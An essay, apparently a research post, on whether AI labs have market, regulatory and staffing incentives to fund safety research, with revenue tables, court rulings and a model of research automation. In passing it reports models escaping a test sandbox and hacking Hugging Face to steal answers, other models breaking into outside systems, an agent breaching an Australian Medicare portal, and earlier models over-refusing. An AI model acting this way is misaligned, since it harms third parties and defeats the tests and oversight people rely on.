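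Polls from the time suggest that many people agreed with Anthropic. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 American adults on February 25. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even when the government disagrees, and 53% said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An ITIF memo (2026) on the same poll adds that 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Two weeks later, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

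None of these people were rewarding safety research. Amodei could have refused the Pentagon's terms even if Anthropic had never employed an interpretability researcher. People could also easily understand the refusal and see that the company had lost a contract over it. A paper on deceptive models is harder to understand, and publishing it involves no such visible loss.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

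A serious safety failure can also show whether safety affects public trust and sales. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. It had removed their guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, a closed system meant to keep them off the internet. Instead of solving one of the tests, the models broke out of the sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers. The Center for AI Safety reports that they were outside the sandbox for several days before OpenAI noticed, and that they hacked other companies too.

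Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI admitted days later that its models were responsible. If customers punish labs for carelessness, OpenAI's revenue for July to September should have suffered.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.6 billion | 144% |
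| July–September | $10 billion | Almost 50% | $17 billion | 47% |

OpenAI had its best quarter yet. It had been losing ground to Anthropic before the incident, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026), but afterwards it grew slightly faster than Anthropic. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the recovery to better models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Dina (2026) cautions in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the two companies count sales through partners differently, though this affects growth rates less than totals.

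The break-in may still have cost OpenAI money. Without it, revenue might have grown by 55%, or the company might have needed smaller price cuts. But a large boycott would be easy to see in these figures, particularly one by businesses. OpenAI says its annualized revenue from business customers doubled during the quarter.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. It ended November at an annualised rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of the new model. Forlini also describes strong competition from Google, Amazon and Anthropic, and doesn't mention the break-in as a cause. Safety may have played an indirect part,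 since OpenAI had cancelled a model by early October because of problems found in testing, which left it with one less product to sell whether or not customers cared about the reason.

Customers had some reasons to stay. The models that escaped were running in a test without their normal guardrails, so a company using ChatGPT to draft contracts might reasonably have thought its own risk hadn't changed. Anthropic was not an obviously safer choice, since its models had also broken into outside systems, in cases going back to April. Buyers can punish a company effectively only if they can tell it apart from the others, as in Klein and Leffler's account of reputation as a bond.

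OpenAI's conduct after the break-in may also have limited the damage. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the breach. A lab needs people who can work out what its models did and why, and a safety team can provide them. If that help preserves a valuable business relationship, some of the return on safety research comes after an incident.

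### Research and grades

None of these surveys asked customers whether a lab's published safety research affected what they bought. YouGov's brand data from February to July 2026 comes closest to explaining Claude's appeal to consumers. In Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), a YouGov executive says Claude does well on perceived accuracy, although fewer people have heard of it. Accuracy is a quality of the product that users can partly judge for themselves.

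Safety research might influence customers indirectly. A security consultant who reads Anthropic's papers might recommend Claude to a hospital whose managers have never seen them. Surveys of the managers would miss this. A better test would show buyers pairs of suppliers with the same performance and privacy terms, vary the price and whether the supplier publishes safety research, and measure how much extra buyers would pay for a supplier that does.

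Public scorecards are meant to let customers judge labs' safety work without reading the papers. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In its summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

These grades have had no visible commercial effect. About six months later, OpenAI still received roughly 56% of what the companies in a16z's survey spent on AI models, and a Google brand gained the most trust over the year. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, but Wheatley credits its coding tool, Claude Code. The differences between the top grades were also small, so buyers had little reason to switch. A wider gap might matter more, especially if insurers or government purchasing rules referred to the grades.

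### When caution annoys customers

Some people who follow the industry think that safety has already lost in the market. They argue that users objected to models that lectured them or refused harmless requests, and that the labs that moved fastest won the customers. They are partly right. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused requests unnecessarily, and it advertised the improvement.

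Refusing too many requests is a product fault that safety research can help fix. A model that can't distinguish a novelist's question about poison from a murderer's has to refuse both or answer both. Better safety training lets it help the novelist, which is good for sales. The argument that caution hurts sales fits 2024 better than 2026, when the lab best known for caution was earning more than OpenAI.

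Customers could still punish other kinds of caution, such as a release delayed for more testing, without disliking safety at all.

### Saving results for later

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that labs may hold back important safety results until the public cares more about safety, because publishing them then would do more for their reputation. The post offers this as a possible incentive and gives no example of a lab doing it.

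Waiting is a gamble, because a rival may publish the same result first. Suppose a paper would earn a lab goodwill worth V₀ today or V₁ if it waits T years. If h is the chance each year that a rival gets there first, r is the interest rate, and coming second earns nothing, waiting pays only if

V₁ × ((1 − h) / (1 + r))^T > V₀

Suppose the paper is worth $1 million today and would be worth $3 million in two years, with an interest rate of 10%. If there is a 20% chance each year that a rival publishes first, waiting is worth about $1.6 million and the lab should hold the paper back. If the chance is 50%, waiting is worth about $600,000 and the lab should publish now. Automation would probably raise this chance, since automated researchers at rival labs could rediscover a result sooner, giving labs a reason to publish sooner.

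The post also describes cases where publishing would hurt a lab's image no matter when it happened. A company might hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, because outsiders would ask why it wasn't using it. It might also prefer not to describe a danger it can't yet solve. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to research that drew attention to extinction risks. Leo Gao, who works there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research on such risks. Concern for its reputation can therefore lead a lab to fund safety research but also to withhold the findings that outsiders most need.

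Self-driving car makers offer a partial parallel. In interviews for an April 2025 study that the post cites, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors, which made their companies reluctant to share crash data. But crash data directly helps a company build a better car, so the companies had a reason to guard it even if the public would never have given them credit for sharing it.

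### Who does the research

Staff may value working beside a respected safety team, but customers have little reason to care whether a lab employs one. A bank that wants to know how often Claude leaks confidential files needs a sound test and an honest report of the result. If an AI system can design and run the test, the bank gets the same protection at a lower cost to Anthropic. Automation could therefore replace most of a lab's human safety researchers without weakening its reputational reason to fund safety research, as long as customers still found the work convincing.

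Customers might not yet trust safety research that AI systems produce. In METR's recent trial, AI systems designed tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A customer might also hesitate to accept one Claude model's assurance that another is safe, since both could share the same fault and Anthropic would profit from a favourable answer. Labs may therefore need outsiders to vouch for research that their own systems produce. OpenAI already turned to METR after the Hugging Face break-in.

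## How governments have treated labs that invest in safety

Customers rarely ask for proof that a lab's safety work is sound, but governments can demand it by law. The regulatory motive also depends on officials treating a lab better because it funds safety research. The main rules adopted since 2023 offer little such reward. Most require documents, tests and incident reports, which labs can produce whether they do a lot of safety research or very little.

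### From promises to legal duties

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. One was to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, and it included a general commitment to advancing safety research. The companies did not commit to spending a particular amount, and the government had no penalty for a company that did nothing. They also agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find dangers, to share what they learned about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other promises were to help users recognise AI-made content, publish what their models could and couldn't do, and apply AI to major social problems.

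In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies act voluntarily to prevent a law. If the labs hoped to do the same, they gained about three months before President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models, in October 2023, to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office in January 2025, so an election, rather than the labs' safety work, ended the requirement.

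California, New York and the European Union have since passed binding laws.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary, from July 2023 | Test models, share information, protect weights, prioritise research on risks | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
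| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

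SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they will do about it, and how they protect the weights. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the company must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

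The New York legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned companies from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it is setting up an office to oversee them.

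The European rules start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Act states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains one way to meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, hold back any model that exceeds that level, and usually bring in independent evaluators. They must also give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing power, which is roughly what OpenAI's superalignment team asked for and didn't get.

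### Does any of this reward research?

SB 53 requires a lab that spends $500 million a year on interpretability to publish the same documents as one that spends nothing on it. The law also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research in the public interest, but the cluster depends on state funding and would mainly help people outside the labs.

Europe comes closer to rewarding research. The code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, and it lets a company use a new method that works as well as the established one. When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the code. A lab whose researchers invent a cheaper test for dangerous behaviour could therefore save money on compliance, and a signatory might pay a smaller fine. These benefits depend on what the research produces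 or what the company has promised, not on how much it spends on safety.

The American fines are too small to change a large lab's budget by themselves. Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. Besides the $1 million fine, breaking SB 53 could embarrass a lab or help someone suing it.

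SB 53's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. Besides catastrophes, it covers stolen weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It may not cover an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without hurting anyone.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But some of the bills introduced in Congress after the Hugging Face break-in would let the government suspend dangerous models. A lab planning its safety budget can't be sure which approach it will face in three years, so it has less to gain from pleasing any one set of officials.

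### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the early history of the dispute, most of which neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under limits that Anthropic wrote into its terms. While those limits applied, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, so a cautious reputation was evidently no obstacle at that stage.

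In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It could enforce these bans only through the contract, because it had no way to see how the military used Claude or to switch it off.

Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials on January 9, 2026 to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would name it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of declaring Claude essential to national security and forcing Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Anthropic refused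 publicly on February 26.

The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to agreement.

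Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. Replacing even $2 billion would take more than eight million new subscribers paying $240 a year.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws to blacklist it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. The law at issue there concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

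The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under a broader procurement law passed in 2018. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict.

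On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

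The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

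### What the government objected to

The two courts explained the government's actions differently. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and negotiated politely in private, and that nobody suggested the company was a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

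On either account, officials were not objecting to safety research. A lab that had published all of Anthropic's papers and then signed the contract would probably have kept its government business. OpenAI employed safety researchers too and announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order. The dispute is strong evidence that a company can lose official favour when its safety stance limits what the government can do.

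Safety research contributed indirectly to Anthropic's refusal, since a lab that had tested its model less would have had less reason to refuse. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, based on how the model had behaved in training and testing.

The case also shows how alignment work can worry a government that distrusts the company doing it. Anthropic said it had no hidden switch inside Claude, but the majority answered that the company still shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Every lab does this, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models. Officials complained that Anthropic might use this ordinary control to serve its own principles. Governments may care more about whose values a model has as labs get better at making those values last.

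Anthropic regained some access because of its models' capabilities. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, a powerful new model it was offering to selected organisations for defence against cyberattacks. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it, according to news reports cited in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's cautious release may have helped, but the agency is unlikely to have wanted a safe model that was poor at finding security flaws.

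### Australia and the Medicare breach

When one lab causes an incident, officials may respond by regulating the whole industry. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government in September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays in Canberra too, so the company may not have been responsible for all of the slow response.

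At a parliamentary hearing in early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described new internal measures for controlling rogue agents. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White presents these measures as an attempt to win back the confidence of officials and consumers. Here the regulatory motive led OpenAI to pay for security controls after a failure rather than research beforehand. Anthropic had to appear at the same hearing, even though the agent involved wasn't its own.

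The apology didn't stop the government from planning new rules. It had already signalled in September that laws starting in 2027 might make companies report breaches (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). On November 10 it announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026), and it also intends "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

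The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that one was to consider requiring AI safety incidents, including cases where a model misbehaves, to be reported within a set time. Another proposal was to draw up options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government released the recommendations but not the findings behind them.

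The proposed offence could reward safety work more directly than the American laws do. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing it had adequate procedures to stop its staff paying bribes. If the AI version included such a defence, a lab could use its monitoring systems and tests as evidence in court. Research that improved those systems would then reduce the risk of conviction. The government has only agreed to look at options, so the defence may never exist.

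### Whose interests do the rules serve?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying that it used fear to win regulation that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture means an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors.

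The history of California's SB 53 gives the accusation some support. The law requires large developers to have a document much like the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published two years earlier. Before endorsing SB 53, Anthropic had also asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, a tougher bill. By deciding early what a safety policy looked like, the labs strongly influenced what the law required.

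SB 53 is a poor tool for keeping out start-ups, because its main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. It also does little to hold back Anthropic's large rivals, because they already had safety policies. Even if a rival had to spend an extra $15 million a year to comply, that would be less than 0.2% of the $10 billion OpenAI earned in a single quarter. If the labs captured this law, they probably benefited mainly because it required so little of them.

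Defenders of the labs' role reply that governments need their expertise. Officials who misunderstand the technology can impose rules that do harm without making anyone safer. The Pentagon dispute supports the defenders' point. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation or let its behaviour drift as new data came in. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model doesn't change and that the company can't access it, and the government abandoned much of its original argument.

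Labs' expertise is a good reason for governments to consult them, but not to rely on them alone. A lab's researchers may know better than anyone how a test works, but their employer has billions of dollars at stake in whether the law requires it. Governments can depend less on the labs by hiring their own testers, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, or by giving outside evaluators a right to examine models. Safety research that the labs publish also helps, because officials can use it to question the companies that paid for it.

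### Legal duties when AI does the research

SB 53 bases a lab's duties on its computing power and revenue, so a lab with 50 human researchers would have the same duties as one with 5,000. Legal duties could therefore keep some safety work going after a lab had stopped worrying about its staff's approval. They would still depend partly on employees, whom California protects when they report serious dangers. If AI systems ran most of the tests, fewer employees would be able to notice problems.

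Automation should also make compliance cheaper. AI systems can already draft reports and help run evaluations. If the yearly cost of meeting a rule fell from $20 million to $4 million, a lab would have less reason to lobby against it, and lawmakers could ask for more without adding to the burden. But the lab might keep the $16 million in savings. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a standard set too low can even reduce investment in safety.

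As research gets cheaper, how much a lab must do depends on how the rule is written. SB 53 lets each company choose its own risk thresholds and rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Europe's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations becomes more demanding as methods improve, so if automated researchers found better tests, every lab would eventually have to use them. Someone has to decide what counts as state of the art, and the labs will know the most about it.

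The rules also differ in how well they cover automated research. A lab can run thousands of automated researchers for months before it releases anything, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Testing models just before release would come too late in such cases. The summaries of risks from internal use that California requires are better suited to them, though companies write these summaries themselves and the public doesn't see them.

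## What happens to researchers' bargaining power as AI does more of the research

Wanting to attract and keep researchers gives a lab a reason to fund safety research only as long as it needs them, and AI is learning to do their work. Laws and customers can put pressure even on a lab that has hardly any employees.

### What AI can already do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

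The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62.

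Some of the labs' own figures are more dramatic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it.

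The gain from AI is smaller on measures closer to what a lab wants. Engineers merge eight times as much code and researchers think they get four times as much done, but METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and it gets 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

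Coding is only part of research, so extra code doesn't raise output in proportion. In a standard economic model where coding contributes a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code would double the output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold figure implies coding agents alone more than doubled productivity, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

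The best researchers are scarce mainly because few people are as good at deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. Participants worked on eight open-ended AI research problems by describing experiments in words, which a coding agent then carried out. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem, and some of the experts had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Models were measured against the best human attempt at each problem.

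Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard, reaching the same results 2.3 times as efficiently in computing time (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results was doubling about every 14.6 months.

The problems had quick, easily checked results. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance and barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. *TasteVal* didn't test whether a researcher working with Opus 5.5 does better than Opus 5.5 alone, which a lab needs to know when deciding whether to keep the researcher.

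A test by Anthropic suggests that people still contribute something to research. The company picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

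### More valuable, then replaceable

Labs haven't cut staff in response to automation. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been more than doubling every year, and pay has risen too. Labs are also competing for the people who might automate other people's jobs. Axios reports, for example, that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, and was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

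We should expect high pay for a while. A researcher can bargain for what the lab would lose if they left, which may be much less than what they produce. Suppose that without AI a researcher does work worth $2 million a year, and the lab gets none of it if they leave. When the researcher directs AI agents, they produce $10 million a year together, while the agents alone would produce $1 million. The lab should now be willing to pay up to $9 million a year to keep the researcher. Suppose that a few years later the agents alone produce $11.5 million a year, and the researcher raises that to $12 million. The research is worth more than before, but the lab would lose only $500,000 a year if the researcher left.

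The number of researchers can rise and fall in a similar way. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of judgement and hires people to carry out the work. When AI takes over some of their tasks, each project becomes cheaper and the laboratory takes on more projects. Each project also needs fewer people. With X as the amount of work and s as the share of tasks that AI does, the number of staff is

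staff = X × (1 − s)

X grows as costs fall, according to

X = C × (β / c)^(1 / (1 − β)), where c = q − (q − p) × s

Here C is the leader's judgement, q is the cost of having a person do a task, and p is the cost of having AI do it. The parameter β measures how well the laboratory can use extra work when the leader's attention is limited. In Fourie's benchmark case, β is 0.6 and AI costs a tenth as much as a person. A laboratory that started with 100 researchers would change as follows.

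| Share of tasks done by AI | Amount of work, compared with the start | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 223 |
| 80% | 24 | 482 |
| 93% | 93 | 653 |
| 98% | 209 | 418 |
| 99% | 255 | 255 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

In this model, a laboratory could hand four fifths of its tasks to AI and still employ nearly five times as many people as before. Staff who watched only the headcount would have little warning before it fell, because the whole fall happens while AI takes over the last 7% of tasks. But if people must always do more than 7.4% of the work, the number of researchers in the benchmark case rises and stays at the higher level.

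Fourie forecasts that teams in fields such as pure mathematics, where AI could in principle do every task, will peak in size in early 2027 if laboratories adopt AI immediately, and in mid-2028 allowing for delays. If adoption stops between 80% and 100% of tasks, there is only about a 50% chance that teams will shrink at all. Data on scientific authors up to 2025 show no effect of AI on team size, which Fourie attributes to researchers having barely started using coding agents by then.

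To get these dates, Fourie estimates the share of research tasks AI can do by dividing METR's time horizon by the sum of that horizon and the length of a typical research task. If a typical task takes seven hours, a 27-hour horizon means that AI can do about 79% of tasks. At METR's rate of progress, the share would pass 91%, the middle of Fourie's estimates for the turning point, in another five months. But if AI did 79% of the work at Anthropic, the same staff should be able to do nearly five times as much research, and METR found that the pace of progress had only doubled. Either AI does much less of the work than the formula implies, or something other than labour is holding research back.

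Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and a few other leading models, and that chips and other computing hardware made up most of the rest. Fourie's model has no separate cost for experiments, and adding one changes the result substantially. Suppose that a laboratory initially spends as much on computing for experiments as on researchers, and that automation doesn't reduce this expense. Replacing people then makes each project only slightly cheaper, so the laboratory expands much less. The number of researchers peaks at barely 1% above its starting level, when AI does about 19% of the tasks. If computing costs more than 1.25 times as much as staff, the number falls as soon as automation begins.

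Epoch's figures imply that automation should already be reducing the number of researchers at frontier labs. That number keeps rising, so labs must be hiring largely because of other factors, such as the enormous sums they have raised and their fast-growing revenue. Rapid hiring is therefore weak evidence that AI has made researchers harder to do without. If this money ran out, as it might after a long fall in AI shares, labs could quickly find out how many researchers they needed.

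### The value of a contented workforce

The earlier formula for the talent motive, N × w × d + N × q × c, shows how this affects a lab's reason for funding safety research. Here q is the fall in the yearly chance of quitting, not Fourie's cost of a task. The table below starts from the earlier example, keeps its 10% pay discount and 5-percentage-point fall in the chance of quitting, and assumes that each departure costs the lab twice a year's pay.

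| Stage | Safety-minded staff | Pay each | Total pay | Saved on pay | Saved on departures | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 500 | $1 million | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Fewer people, worth more | 100 | $5 million | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Mostly replaced | 20 | $1 million | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

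The return depends on the total pay of safety-minded staff, so if a lab lost four fifths of them, the return would stay the same as long as those who remained earned five times as much. Reports of layoffs would therefore be a poor guide to whether the talent motive was weakening. Between the second and third stages, however, the return falls by 96%, and a programme that costs $100 million a year would no longer come close to paying for itself this way.

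The cost of each departure could also rise faster than pay as teams shrink. Axios notes that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. A team of five also loses a fifth of what it knows when one person leaves. The true return in the second stage may therefore be higher than the table shows.

The talent motive would also become much less predictable. When a lab relies on 500 people, a few who stop caring about safety make little difference. If it relied mainly on ten people who directed most of its AI agents, the motive would depend on what those ten thought. At Anthropic, where senior staff reportedly worry more about AI risk than junior staff do, this could strengthen the motive for a time. At a lab whose leading researchers thought the dangers were exaggerated, the motive could disappear even as their pay rose.

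Pay also matters less to a lab's finances as the lab spends more on computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, enough to employ 80,000 people at $1 million each. Much of this computing will serve customers rather than research. Saving $50 million on pay is still worthwhile, but a lab spending on this scale could save as much by paying 0.06% less for computing.

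Expensive computing makes good judgement more valuable. If a lab spends $1 billion on experiments, a researcher who gets the same results with half the computing saves it $500 million. That helps explain why a lab might pay one researcher tens of millions of dollars. But it gives the lab just as strong a reason to let a model choose the experiments once the model chooses better, as Opus 5.5 already does on *TasteVal*'s problems.

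### When the threat to leave stops working

By early 2026 some commentators had concluded that safety researchers were about to lose whatever power they had over the labs. A threat to resign works only if the lab can't easily replace the researcher, and AI was already doing a good part of a junior safety researcher's job. These commentators thought safety researchers might remain scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. The labs were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the new shareholders would want the most capable models used for products rather than safety research. The commentators therefore argued that anyone who wanted commitments from a lab should get them soon, in a form that would be expensive to abandon later, such as terms in customers' contracts.

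The argument is right that a threat must be credible to be effective. The staff letters of 2026 had already shown that hundreds of signatures achieve little when nobody expects the signers to leave. But the argument focuses too much on safety researchers, who may never have had much of this bargaining power.

If labs fund safety teams mainly to keep capabilities researchers happy, the talent motive doesn't depend on how easily AI could replace the safety team. An engineer who makes training cheaper and wants to work somewhere responsible has the same influence whether people or AI systems do the safety research. The talent motive would weaken only when AI replaced that engineer. A lab's managers could then spend months deciding how much to trust AI systems able to replace their best capabilities researchers, and safety research might matter most during those months. So it seems too strong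 to claim, as some people who take this view do, that the motive would weaken too late to matter because such systems would already be making the important decisions.

AI may also take longer to replace safety researchers than other staff. A model can practise inventing training methods and learn from the results, because a score shows whether each method is an improvement. A test for deception is much harder to score, since a low rate of detected lies could mean that the model is honest or that the test is bad. METR's staff rejected all the tests of AI systems that models designed for them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

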